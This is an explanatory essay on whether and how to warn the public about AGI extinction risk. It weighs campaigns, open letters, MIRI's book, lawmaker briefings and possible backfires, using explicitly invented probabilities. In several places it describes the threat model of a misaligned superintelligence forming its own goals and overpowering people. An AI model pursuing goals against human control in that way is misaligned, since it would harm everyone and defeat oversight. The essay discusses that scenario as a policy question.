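# Should the public be warned about AGI risk, and how much of that work should researchers do?

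## The question and how it arose

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Several companies are trying to build both, and some of the researchers closest to the work think this could cause human extinction. They call this an existential risk, a term that also covers any permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Since 2023, a growing number of these researchers, along with activists who share their fear, have warned the general public. Others who agree the danger is real think such campaigns waste effort or make matters worse.

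The fear starts from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting a huge quantity of numbers until its outputs are good, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, and they cannot reliably tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, argue that a sufficiently intelligent system would develop goals of its own, that these goals would bring it into conflict with people, and that people would lose. The system would not need to be malicious, since one that was indifferent to people could still use the matter they are made of for something else. Yudkowsky had earlier written in TIME that he does not expect engineers to fix the problem by learning from their failures, as they do in other fields, because the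 first serious failure would kill everyone.

People disagree about how likely any of this is. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is the obvious outcome of building superintelligence under present conditions, while Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Many others think both estimates are far too high. But someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both ask whether a campaign reduces that risk.

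Yudkowsky argued in TIME that the public should step in, even if the problem is technical, because many researchers privately expect a catastrophe but carry on, believing that others would continue if they quit. Each of them may be acting sensibly given what the rest are doing, but together they produce an outcome none of them wants. Friends had told him that people outside the industry tended to reply "maybe we should not build AGI, then" when they first heard of the risk, and he found this saner than anything he had heard from insiders in twenty years.

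### Three decisions

Arguments about warning the public tend to run together three decisions, which different people have to make on different evidence.

Donors and founders decide whether awareness campaigns should exist and how much money they should get. An awareness campaign is organised work to inform the general public about AGI risk and persuade them to take it seriously. These campaigns compete with other uses of the money, such as direct work on the problem (for example, alignment research or drafting policy) and field-building, which means recruiting, training and funding the people who do that work.

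Whether a given researcher should take part is a separate question. The answer depends on how well they explain things, whether a television producer would call them, and what research would go undone in the meantime. It also depends on how much time they would give. An hour of interviews a week takes up a fortieth of a forty-hour week, while leaving for a campaign job takes up all of it, so an argument strong enough to justify the interviews may be far too weak to justify the job change.

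It is easy to confuse whether public campaigns are worthwhile with whether a particular researcher should work on them. A researcher who hears a good case for campaigns might conclude that they ought to join one, although the best campaign staff may be people who could never have done alignment research. Another might decide that campaigning is useless because they hate being on camera. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, treated the two questions separately in its 2024 communications strategy. It put no resources into organising protests but was glad that other groups were doing so, and some of its staff joined protests as individuals.

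### Audiences and kinds of activity

Advocacy, defined broadly as any public work to persuade people about AI risk, has at least four audiences, which can do different things. Members of the public can vote, donate, protest and write to their representatives. Policymakers and their advisers can write and enforce laws. Possible recruits, such as students and engineers, can start to work on the risk directly. AI developers can slow a project or refuse to work on it.

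An argument that persuades one of these groups may do little for another. A student considering a career in alignment needs the technical argument, and a senator also needs some sign that voters care. Campaigners often address one audience to influence another. ControlAI, the campaign group behind *Superintelligent AI*, describes its work as informing millions of people, helping tens of thousands contact their representatives, and briefing hundreds of policymakers directly. Speakers also cannot choose who hears them, since AI developers watch the news too.

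The kinds of activity differ in how much effort they take and how much of the argument they can present. An open letter can present very little of it, but well-known signatories can make it news within a day. A book has room for the whole case but takes a year or more to produce. Some figures for the other methods come from a 2025 online debate under the post *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*. The founder of the French Center for AI Safety reported there that his organisation had worked with nine French YouTubers, and that one of the resulting videos passed 3.5 million views in a month. An organiser of protests in San Francisco put attendance at between 25 and 40. The view count and the attendance figure both come from people who favour the method they were describing, and neither measures how many people changed their minds.

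Warnings from insiders differ from other warnings because employees of AI companies see models before release and so have evidence that outsiders lack. Those who resign to speak also make a sacrifice. Such people are very few, and no campaign can produce them on demand.

### Before 2023

Public warnings about AI came before the campaigns. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the new software that helped him speak. The BBC's report, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, also included the views of less gloomy experts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote books for general readers, the entrepreneur Elon Musk raised the subject in interviews, and a few talks on it drew millions of views online.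 Since 2021, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory has worked mainly to inform the public.

Most people working on the problem still held back from warning the public. Many belonged to or had ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. A post on the movement's forum, *Alignment is hard. Communicating that is harder*, pointed out how odd it was that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranked AI safety first among the world's problems while the topic never came up in the news. The post attributed the silence to a rough consensus that being blunt with the wider public would cause "social havoc".

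Freitas-Groff was one of the early dissenters. In *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he rejected the idea that winning over the public would be counterproductive. He thought confrontational outreach might polarise people but careful, friendly outreach need not, and that the gains could in any case outweigh the harm from some bad explanations.

Five years later, the reluctance remained. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, wrote that people worried about extinction had "dismissed and ignored" strategies for actively slowing AI down, and she agreed with another writer that the subject was under a "quasi-taboo". Her topic was broader than public awareness, but her list of ways to slow AI included telling the world about the danger through television, opinion pieces, science fiction and convincing demonstrations. She added that she had only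 one person's view of a large community. It bothered her most that her colleagues would spend a decade and a half on an extremely ambitious technical problem but dismiss persuading large numbers of people as too ambitious to consider.

### The public turn

That changed within about ten weeks in spring 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories early on, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

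Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought its demands did not go far enough. His article in TIME on 29 March called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted a limit, lowered over time, on the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and he wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Some readers took this as a call for violence, or even for nuclear strikes. Within two days he added two long clarifications, in which he distinguished lawful from unlawful force and denied that he had proposed any first use of nuclear weapons.

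Some people inside the community wanted more of this attention. *Keep chasing AI safety press coverage*, a forum post from the same week, urged readers to keep up the momentum by seeking as much coverage as possible, and it drew a lot of disagreement in the comments.

The best-known document of that spring was the *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. In a single sentence, the signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks of that scale. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to make it easier to voice a worry that people found hard to raise, and to create common knowledge, so that everyone, including the experts who took the risk seriously, would know that many experts did. When it announced the statement on a forum,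 as the *Statement on AI Extinction*, the centre also hoped to make such opinions easier to express without embarrassment.

The statement's main purpose was to show who would sign it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

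The short statement could attract such prominent signatories because it left so much out. It gave no probability or date, did not explain how extinction would come about, and proposed no policy. People could sign it and keep building the AI systems in question, as several signatories did. It is good evidence that by 2023 the worry was respectable among leading experts, but weak evidence about anything else. The centre cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, so a good deal of public unease predated the statement.

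### Campaigns, a bestseller and a resignation

Joep Meindertsma, who had put his job on hold because he was worried about AI, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) traces the group's name to the March open letter and distinguishes it from Stop AI, a group that has taken direct action against OpenAI. The first milestone listed in PauseAI's *About Us* is a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The group held coordinated protests in thirteen countries in May 2024 and its largest protest up to then in June 2025, outside Google DeepMind's London office. It now has chapters in about a dozen countries and wants frontier development halted until developers can prove it safe.

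ControlAI seeks a ban on developing superintelligence and focuses much of its effort on legislators. It says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024, and that more than 125 lawmakers in the United Kingdom support its campaign.

MIRI spent most of its existence on technical alignment research before turning to public communication in 2023. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in the United States on 16 September 2025 after about eighteen months of preparation. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) describes the intended readership as "Not just policymakers and technical folks, but everyone." The book became a New York Times bestseller, and its coverage included both The Atlantic and Steve Bannon's podcast.

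The bluntness of MIRI's book reopened an old disagreement among people who worry about AGI risk. As Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes it, one camp prefers a moderate, cautious style that keeps relations open with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and might respond to a plain, unhedged case. Both sides say what they honestly believe, and each also thinks its own style is better publicity.

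By September 2026, warnings about AGI risk were leading the news. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger publicly agreed with him (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Within 36 hours Coxon's warning had 142 million views on X, and members of Congress from both parties were responding to it (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *We're living in an AI twilight zone*). VandeHei and Allen also point out that far more senior people, including Anthropic's chief executive, had been giving similar warnings for years. Coxon's warning caught on because of its tone and timing, which are hard for a campaign to plan.

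### The links in the argument

The case for warning the public depends on four conditions. Public awareness has to lead to something that lowers the risk, such as a law, slower development by companies or more researchers. The benefit has to outweigh any harm from the publicity, such as persuading a government that it must have AGI before its rivals. Campaigns have to change what people believe at a cost that compares well with other uses of the money. And the people they persuade have to act. Someone can tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity but still vote based on petrol prices, so agreement matters less than salience, which is how high an issue ranks among a person's reasons to vote, donate or protest.

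Those links bear on whether campaigns should exist, but a researcher deciding how to spend their time also needs to consider the marginal value of advocacy, which is the good done by one more unit of effort given what others already do. Now that the subject is in the headlines, that value may have fallen because there are more advocates, or risen because more people are listening. Advocacy can also exhaust the people who do it and frighten the people who hear it. It takes time from other work, which for an alignment researcher may be work that few others could do. That researcher could therefore be right to turn down an interview even if campaigns deserve all the money they get.

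## How public awareness could reduce the risk

Public worry makes AI systems safer only if someone acts on it. Voters might demand rules, skilled people and donors might move into safety work, or staff, customers and investors might push AI companies to take more care. Another argument for warning the public is that people are entitled to know about a danger that others impose on them, whatever the results.

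### From a headline to a law

MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI all want governments to step in. Noah Wilson gives the basic reasoning in an essay on AI outreach, written for a course on AI safety. Competition pushes companies to speed up, and he doubts that safety research will catch up before one of them builds AGI, so researchers need more time. He thinks only governments can slow everyone down, and that they will do it only if a mass movement forces them to, as he thinks public concern once did with nuclear weapons. MIRI also thinks alignment research is very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction, and expects that public opinion will have to shift further before governments act.

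For a campaign to lower the risk this way, six things have to happen, each depending on the ones before:

P(success) = P(hear) × P(believe | hear) × P(rank high | believe) × P(press | rank high) × P(law | press) × P(lower risk | law)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition stands for all the earlier steps. The probabilities are invented and only show how the multiplication works.

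| Step | What has to happen | Invented probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear | Most voters hear the warning | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Believe | Most of those who hear it think it is probably true | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Rank high | Enough believers count it among their top few issues | 0.1 | 0.054 |
| Press | They write, donate, protest and vote in numbers that legislators notice | 0.5 | 0.027 |
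| Law | Governments pass a law restricting advanced AI | 0.3 | 0.0081 |
| Lower risk | The law substantially lowers the risk | 0.4 | 0.0032 |

The result is about 0.3%, or 1 in 300, even though most of the steps look achievable. If a campaign made it certain that voters hear the warning and believe it, the total would rise only to 0.6%. A campaign that only doubled the chance that people rank the issue high would do slightly better, at 0.65%. If the chance that people rank the issue high stays at 0.1, the total cannot exceed 10%, even if every other step is certain.

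A campaign also doesn't account for the whole 0.3%, because part of that chance would have existed without it. If the campaign only raised the probability of the weak step from 0.08 to 0.1, it added about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 chance in 1,500. That may still be worth a lot of money to someone who thinks everyone's life is at stake. But the same stakes also make small chances of success in alignment research valuable, so they don't determine which of the two to fund.

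The formula can also make campaigns look worse than they are. A visible AI disaster could raise several of the later probabilities at once, which someone who estimates each one for an ordinary year will miss. ControlAI can also persuade a legislator in a meeting without voters first ranking AI as their top issue. But the formula also leaves out the chance that publicity raises the risk.

Real figures suggest that the example puts the weak step in roughly the right place. In an October 2025 YouGov poll, 53% of American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Yet PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) records that in the midterm elections a year later, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. In another survey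 before the vote, living costs ranked well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

Few people have contacted a politician about AGI risk. ControlAI (2026) counts more than 30,000 people who had used its tools to write to their lawmakers in the United States and Britain by January 2026, which is fewer than one in ten thousand people in the two countries. But legislators may not need much more than that to start paying attention. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez credits constituents' emails with making the problem more salient to British MPs. She led those briefings for ControlAI, so she knows the meetings well but is not a neutral judge of why they worked.

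### How much a weak law is worth

MIRI's 2024 communications strategy focuses on convincing policymakers. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and believes nothing less will prevent human extinction. Legislators usually pass laws by trading concessions, and MIRI expects those compromises to leave a bill meant to prevent extinction too weak to work. It concludes that policymakers have to understand for themselves that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

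This is why MIRI refuses to soften its message. Several people advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic and to stay within the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without looking extreme. MIRI replied that plenty of other groups already do this, and that many people at those groups privately agree with MIRI but say something weaker in public. Most importantly, it doubts that a moderate message could motivate such a drastic measure. It accepts that it may lose some invitations in the short term by being blunt.

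While it works towards a shutdown, MIRI also has a smaller request, which it calls an "off-switch". Governments and companies would set up the international controls on computing power that a halt would require, so that they could stop quickly if they later decided to. They could agree to this without believing that it is already time to stop. MIRI's governance team has since drafted an international agreement. MIRI (2025) reports that members of Congress have said the book affected their thinking, but adds that it is not yet clear how much of this will lead to action.

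MIRI is in effect accepting a lower chance of getting a law in return for a better chance that the law works. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a weak law would achieve, and Grace thinks it would achieve quite a lot. Regulators who understand a technology poorly slow it down all the time, often by accident, because obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it run well. Grace quotes the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who predicted that regulation would fail because everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases. She answers with a list of valuable technologies that people have held back anyway, including nuclear power, human cloning and strep A vaccines. American regulators banned human trials of the vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures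 have often ended up similarly cautious without signing a treaty.

Grace would welcome a delay of even a year or two. Safety research would continue in the meantime, relations between rival governments might improve, and the public might come to support a longer delay. Opinion can change very quickly when evidence is mounting, as it did with Covid in February 2020. By her reasoning, even opposition unrelated to extinction could help. EconoTimes reports a poll in which 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community, presumably mostly because of things like noise and electricity bills. But a developer who loses one site may build in the next county.

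Which side is right depends on how hard alignment is. If two more years of research would make a real difference, even clumsy laws that delay AGI briefly are worth having, and a campaign that scares off moderate legislators makes those laws less likely. If researchers would need decades, a short delay only postpones the disaster, and MIRI is right to hold out for a lasting halt.

A British campaign offers some evidence that politicians will support a blunt warning. MPs and their staff told ControlAI, when it first showed them its campaign statement, that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians have since backed it, García Martínez reports. The statement was blunt about the danger, but it asked only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is much milder than a ban.

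The ban has had less success. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support a bill against building superintelligence in Britain. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A British ban would not bind developers in other countries, but the signatories also wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI (ABC News, 2026, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*).

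Similarly, most Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). So far, legislators and voters seem to tolerate an alarming description of the problem more readily than a drastic remedy. MIRI is betting that people who fully take in the description will come to accept the remedy.

### Whether ordinary people are hard to persuade

Grace disagrees with the common objection that the argument for AI risk is too intricate for most people to follow, and that the public has no chance of grasping it if professors reject it. She could not remember ever having trouble discussing the subject with strangers. A make-up artist in a shop ranted to her at length about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago agreed with her excitedly and showed her a copy of *Homo Deus* on his front seat. She guesses that many people assume somebody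 wrote the rules inside a modern AI system, and that they might well start to worry if they learned otherwise.

Grace suspects that the immovable sceptics are mostly in intellectual circles close to the AI safety community, especially on Twitter. If she is right, advocates have been practising on people who are unusually hard to persuade. Someone who follows AI closely and argues about it online has a position to defend, and may have friends or a career in the industry. Nurses and bus drivers have no such stake, and they far outnumber AI enthusiasts. The case for addressing ordinary people is that they have less reason to resist the technical argument, even if they are no better at judging it.

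Her evidence is a handful of conversations, and a driver who keeps a book about the future of humanity on the front seat is not typical. Wilson had more difficulty with his own friends and family, who tended to think the risk sounded like science fiction. Some said that people always predict disaster from new technology and are always wrong. Others could not see why a machine without desires would turn on anyone. He found that short explanations often helped, and most participants in his small pilot study said they were more concerned after reading for a few minutes.

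The Existential Risk Observatory also warns against assuming that telling people about the risk is enough to convince them. It considers public communication a craft. A weak article by someone without contacts will probably never be published, and if it is, it will probably convince few readers. The organisation has not found the public reliably easier to convince than experts.

The YouGov figures support Grace on simple agreement, since more than half of Americans now accept some version of the claim. But Grace had also noticed that people who agreed did not seem to consider AI the world's most pressing problem, and wider agreement does not remove that difficulty.

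The Observatory's main argument for outreach is that people who may have no prospect of contributing to alignment research, such as journalists, film-makers and event organisers, could be very good at explaining why it matters. They add to the total effort without taking anyone away from research. The Observatory also argued that outreach was badly neglected. At the time, a typical news outlet ran perhaps a few articles a year on extinction from AI, compared with dozens or hundreds on climate change, and the Observatory knew of no other institute dedicated to outreach.

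The claim about neglect is out of date now that PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI all campaign. The point about skills still holds, provided that campaigns hire people with those skills, which they do not always manage to do. MIRI says that its chief executive, president and governance researchers have held most of its meetings with policymakers and national security officials, and it wants more spokespeople partly for that reason.

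### People and money for safety work

Publicity can also lower the risk by bringing new people and money into direct work. This takes far fewer converts than swaying a national election, because even a hundred capable researchers could start several new lines of work. This route also has the clearest record of success. Grace points out that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few other early writers persuaded a number of people, including her, to worry about AI, without any compelling, accessible account that took less than two hours to read.

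A new recruit has to hear the argument, decide they can help, learn the necessary skills, find a job or a grant, and then do something useful before AGI arrives. Publicity helps if the field is short of applicants, but if it is short of experienced supervisors, more applicants mostly means more rejections. Someone who starts a degree because of a television interview may also finish too late to help.

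People recruited to reduce the risk may end up building more capable AI instead. Grace notes that many people from the AI safety community have done this, and that some of them run companies that do so. Hearing about the danger had convinced them that AI mattered enormously, which is a reason to build it as well as to fear it.

Publicity does not reliably bring in donations either. MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years at the end of 2025, a few months after its book became a bestseller and its leaders' interviews drew millions of views. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured the full $1.6 million available from a matching grant. Even added together, these amounts fall well short of its $6 million target. MIRI had recently changed its main activity and did not know how many of its old donors would keep giving, but one might still have expected so much publicity to bring in more.

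Researchers and voters often respond to different things. Someone considering a career in alignment wants to know the open problems, which approaches have failed, and where experts disagree. They also need some hope that their work could succeed. A voter needs to know what companies are building, why serious people think it could kill everyone, and what to ask a politician to do about it. Lawmakers also need to know what to do. One British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to say that he could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". She now raises next steps earlier in her meetings.

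The two messages can also undercut each other. "Alignment will not be solved in time, so shut it down" gives a voter a good reason to support a ban, but a student may reasonably conclude from it that alignment research is a waste of a career. "Alignment is a fascinating problem and we are making progress" might recruit the student but leave the voter thinking that the experts have the problem under control. An organisation that believes the first message can't honestly give students the second just because it works better on them.

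MIRI deals with this partly by varying the depth of its material. It writes introductions for the public, policymakers and their advisers, and continues more demanding discussions with technical readers. It values technical readers because they are its most committed supporters, the least likely to be won over by a slick opposing campaign, and the only audience able to check its reasoning properly. For everyone else, it distinguishes "wave" content, such as news interviews and social media posts, from "rock" content, such as books and websites, which stays useful for years. A stranger might see an interview, look up the book, and then follow MIRI online, where regular reminders keep the subject in mind.

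### Pressure on the companies

AI companies could slow down without any new law. Grace expects that if the world broadly condemned risky AI development, this would "trickle into myriad decisions", including which jobs people take and what policies companies adopt. She thinks plenty of coordination already happens without a treaty or world government, because people avoid doing things that would make others think badly of them.

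Staff have the most leverage, since experienced AI researchers are hard to replace and know what their employers are doing. But when one of them resigns, as Coxon did, the company can hire somebody who worries less. Staff pressure would work only if enough people refused the same project at the same time that their employer could not carry on without them. Grace suggests organising researchers who think their own work might kill everyone.

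Pressure from customers looks less promising. In the YouGov survey where most people thought AI might well destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, according to SmarterArticles. Someone who cancels a subscription loses a useful tool and makes almost no difference to the risk, so a boycott would need many people to act against their own convenience. To act, investors would need to expect the danger to cost them money before any extinction, through lawsuits, regulation or the loss of key staff. The prospect of extinction itself does little to lower share prices, because no investor would survive to profit from predicting it.

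Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs that the risk was a massive deal would produce a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence. Five months later, three such leaders signed the *Statement on AI Risk* but did not slow down. They may have been less worried than their signatures suggested, but a simpler explanation is that each of them expected competitors to carry on regardless.

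Wilson concludes that companies will not slow down voluntarily, and in August 2022 Yudkowsky predicted that the public would be "toothless" against the people running them. Public pressure may do more by making companies more willing to accept a law that also binds their competitors. A chief executive who would like to slow down but fears being overtaken has a reason to support such a law.

### The right to know

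The arguments so far give people a reason to speak only if speaking is likely to work. The right-to-know argument applies even when it isn't. Suppose the engineers at a chemical plant think there is a one in twenty chance that it will explode and destroy the nearby town. They owe the residents a warning even if the mayor will ignore it and nobody can afford to move. According to the argument, people who think AI could cause human extinction owe the whole world a warning for the same reason.

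Grace writes that AI researchers "do not have a moral right to endanger the world". She was answering colleagues who felt that campaigning for slower progress would betray their friends in the industry, and she replied that a demand for caution takes away nothing the industry was entitled to. The public also needs to know about the danger to have much of a say in it. Voters in a September 2026 poll wanted a say in how AI develops, and half of them thought it was moving too fast (Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*).

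The argument applies only if the risk is serious enough that a reasonable person would want to know about it, and it can be outweighed if the warning itself would cause grave harm. It doesn't require agreement on the probability, but if experts disagree, the public is entitled to hear that too, including the view that the danger is very small. Campaigners who leave out the disagreement to keep their message frightening may win more votes, but they can no longer claim to respect people's right to know.

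AI companies and their staff have the greatest duty to warn the public, because they create the danger and have the best evidence about it. An alignment researcher at a university has a lighter duty. They should answer a journalist honestly and not pretend to be less worried than they are, which takes a few hours and doesn't require changing careers.

The right-to-know argument also gives less support for funding campaigns than campaigners might like. It holds that people should have a fair chance to hear about the risk, and a campaign can give them that without changing any votes. Most Americans have now heard the basic claim, so repeating it does less to fulfil that right than telling them things they can't find out for themselves, such as what unreleased systems can do and how worried the people building them are.

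## How awareness campaigns could do harm

A campaign can be a bad idea even if it is very unlikely to backfire. In the invented example in the previous section, the campaign added a 1 in 1,500 chance of a law that substantially lowers the risk. If it also added a 1 in 1,500 chance of raising the risk by as much, the two would cancel out, and the donors' money would buy no expected reduction in risk.

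Critics have suggested that warnings might attract people who want to build AGI, lead to bad laws, use up the public's trust, turn AI into a party-political issue, distract from harms AI already does, or help AI companies sell their products. The evidence for these concerns is very uneven. Early warnings about AGI helped create two of the leading AI companies, and experimenters have tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from other harms. The concern that AI will become a party-political issue rests on a comparison with climate change, and most of the rest is conjecture.

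### Attracting builders and rivals

Grace points out that some people recruited into AI safety end up building AI. The same risk applies to anyone who hears a warning, because nobody can explain that AGI might kill everyone without also explaining that it would be extraordinarily powerful.

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post, in which Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky got many people at OpenAI's end of the field interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who had spent months criticising him. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this account. They write in their book that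 MIRI introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major funder at a MIRI conference, and that they now look back on such effects with "ambivalence or regret". Even *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025), a scathing review of the book, cites both episodes as reasons to take Yudkowsky seriously.

This is the best-documented harm from warnings about AGI, if it was a harm. Other people might have founded similar companies a little later. Some people who worry about AGI even think the world was lucky, because the leading developers might otherwise have been trading firms, or technology giants with no interest in the danger. Nobody can know what would have happened without the warnings. But if they brought AGI closer by a year or two, alignment researchers have that much less time to work.

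A campaign today would probably not have the same effect. The early warnings reached a small number of ambitious technologists and wealthy investors when almost nobody else was discussing AGI, so the people best placed to act on them learned something new. Those people now know far more about AI's capabilities than PauseAI does, and giving leaflets to the general public is unlikely to lead to another OpenAI.

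Awareness campaigns could prompt governments, which came to the subject later and have far more money, to race to build AGI. A version of this worry predates the current campaigns. It holds that no government will take AGI seriously enough to race for it as long as people associate it with the *Terminator* films, but that once AGI becomes respectable, officials may conclude that whoever builds it first could take over the world.

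One reply is that campaigners are publicising the risk, and a government that understands it might prefer an agreement to a race. The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt this. Atomic scientists campaigned to warn the public after 1945, but the United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of warheads. That is only one case, though, and armies can control nuclear weapons, while they would have no use for a superintelligence that nobody can control.

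A warning that people half believe is more dangerous than one they fully accept or reject. A defence minister won't fund superintelligence if he thinks it is impossible or would kill its makers. He might if he thinks it would be powerful and assumes that his own engineers could control it. Campaigners encourage this view when they say "this technology could give someone total power" before explaining why nobody would keep that power. The fear that warnings could backfire in this way is reasonable but remains conjecture. There is no good evidence that a public warning has yet caused a government to start or speed up an AGI programme, and governments have plenty of other ways to learn that AI is powerful.

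Some have proposed a compromise: warning AI researchers but not the general public. This looks less attractive than it once did, because earlier warnings inspired AI researchers to build AGI.

### Bad laws and bad reasons

Public pressure can also lead to a pause or a law that makes things worse. Suppose three companies are close to building AGI, and one is much more careful than the others. If public pressure shames the careful company into pausing for six months, a less careful competitor takes the lead. A law that applies in only one country could similarly put a less careful country in the lead. This objection applies most to voluntary pauses and national bans, and least to the worldwide agreement that MIRI and PauseAI want.

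Laws can also restrict the wrong activity. If voters are angry about chatbots, legislators may limit what companies can sell while leaving them free to train ever more capable systems for their own use. People would see less of the technology and feel safer, but the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would keep growing, because it comes from building the systems. Legislatures also tend to simplify complicated demands, so "restrict the largest training runs" might become something closer to "get rid of algorithms". A government might also use fear of AI as an excuse to take away unrelated freedoms, as some have done with fear of terrorism and drugs.

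Grace thinks that even clumsy regulation slows AI development, which partly addresses this concern. But her argument doesn't cover laws that slow only careful developers or that drive the work into secrecy.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has a related worry about why people would support a law. His best case for mass outreach was that it might create "a mass delusion of incorrect beliefs that implies that AGI is risky", and that the resulting delay might help. He doubted that mass outreach could realistically produce anything better than a delusion. He didn't think the possible delay was a good enough reason for it, and guessed that it would do more harm than good.

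Awareness campaigns could do harm by convincing people of the risk for the wrong reasons, because people's reasons affect what they will accept as a solution. Someone who fears that AI will become conscious and hate us might relax when a company announces that its system has no feelings, even though a system without feelings could still have goals of its own and be uncontrollable. Opponents can also easily embarrass supporters who misunderstand the risk, and those supporters may feel cheated when they learn that their original fear was baseless.

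Advocates can avoid part of this by making an argument that doesn't require any technical understanding. AI companies are trying to build something smarter than people, and experts disagree about whether this would be safe. Carrying on means extinction if the optimists are wrong, which is far worse than the needless delay from slowing down if the pessimists are wrong. An ordinary voter can therefore reasonably ask the companies to stop until somebody knows what they are doing. This argument is honest, and it still holds if some detail of a particular disaster scenario turns out to be wrong. It might even appeal to people who usually stay out of politics because they feel they don't know enough, since it relies on the experts not knowing either, but this is a guess worth testing in a survey.

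The argument still depends on extinction being reasonably likely. Almost any technology could cause a disaster, and if a one-in-a-trillion chance were enough to stop a technology, nobody could build anything. Even if an advocate presents the argument carefully, the evening news may show it next to a picture of a robot with red eyes. Shah's objection is therefore a strong reason to judge a campaign by what its audience believes afterwards, as well as by how many people say they are worried.

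### Crying wolf

The burst of publicity in spring 2023 made some sympathetic observers uneasy. They accepted that AI might cause extinction within a decade but thought it would more likely take longer, perhaps twenty or thirty years. In that case, they pointed out, the public would hear an urgent warning and then see no catastrophe for years. People would enjoy the benefits of AI and put up with some ordinary harms. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly, and politicians who had staked their reputations on it would be embarrassed. People might then have stopped listening by the time the period of greatest danger began.

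Critics of the campaigns already use old predictions in this way. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, sets the book's list of ignored dangers against a list of disasters that never came, from Malthus's population crisis to the Y2K computer bug. He adds that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but concedes that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. Y2K is an awkward example, because programmers spent years repairing software before the deadline, and a warning that works looks like a false alarm afterwards.

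The usual reply to the worry about crying wolf is that AI will keep doing new and startling things, so people are unlikely to see a warning as foolish merely because a few years have passed. A pessimist can answer that impressive products might make the public more trusting. Using a helpful AI system every day for five years feels like good evidence that AI is safe, though it is weak evidence about a much more capable future system.

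More than three and a half years have passed since the open letter of March 2023, and so far the optimists have the stronger case. Coxon's warning in September 2026 reached a far larger audience than the letter's signatories could have expected. But Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, shows how an old warning can count against a new one. He opens by describing alarmed experts and a runaway industry, which readers naturally assume is about autumn 2026, then reveals that the events happened in 2023.

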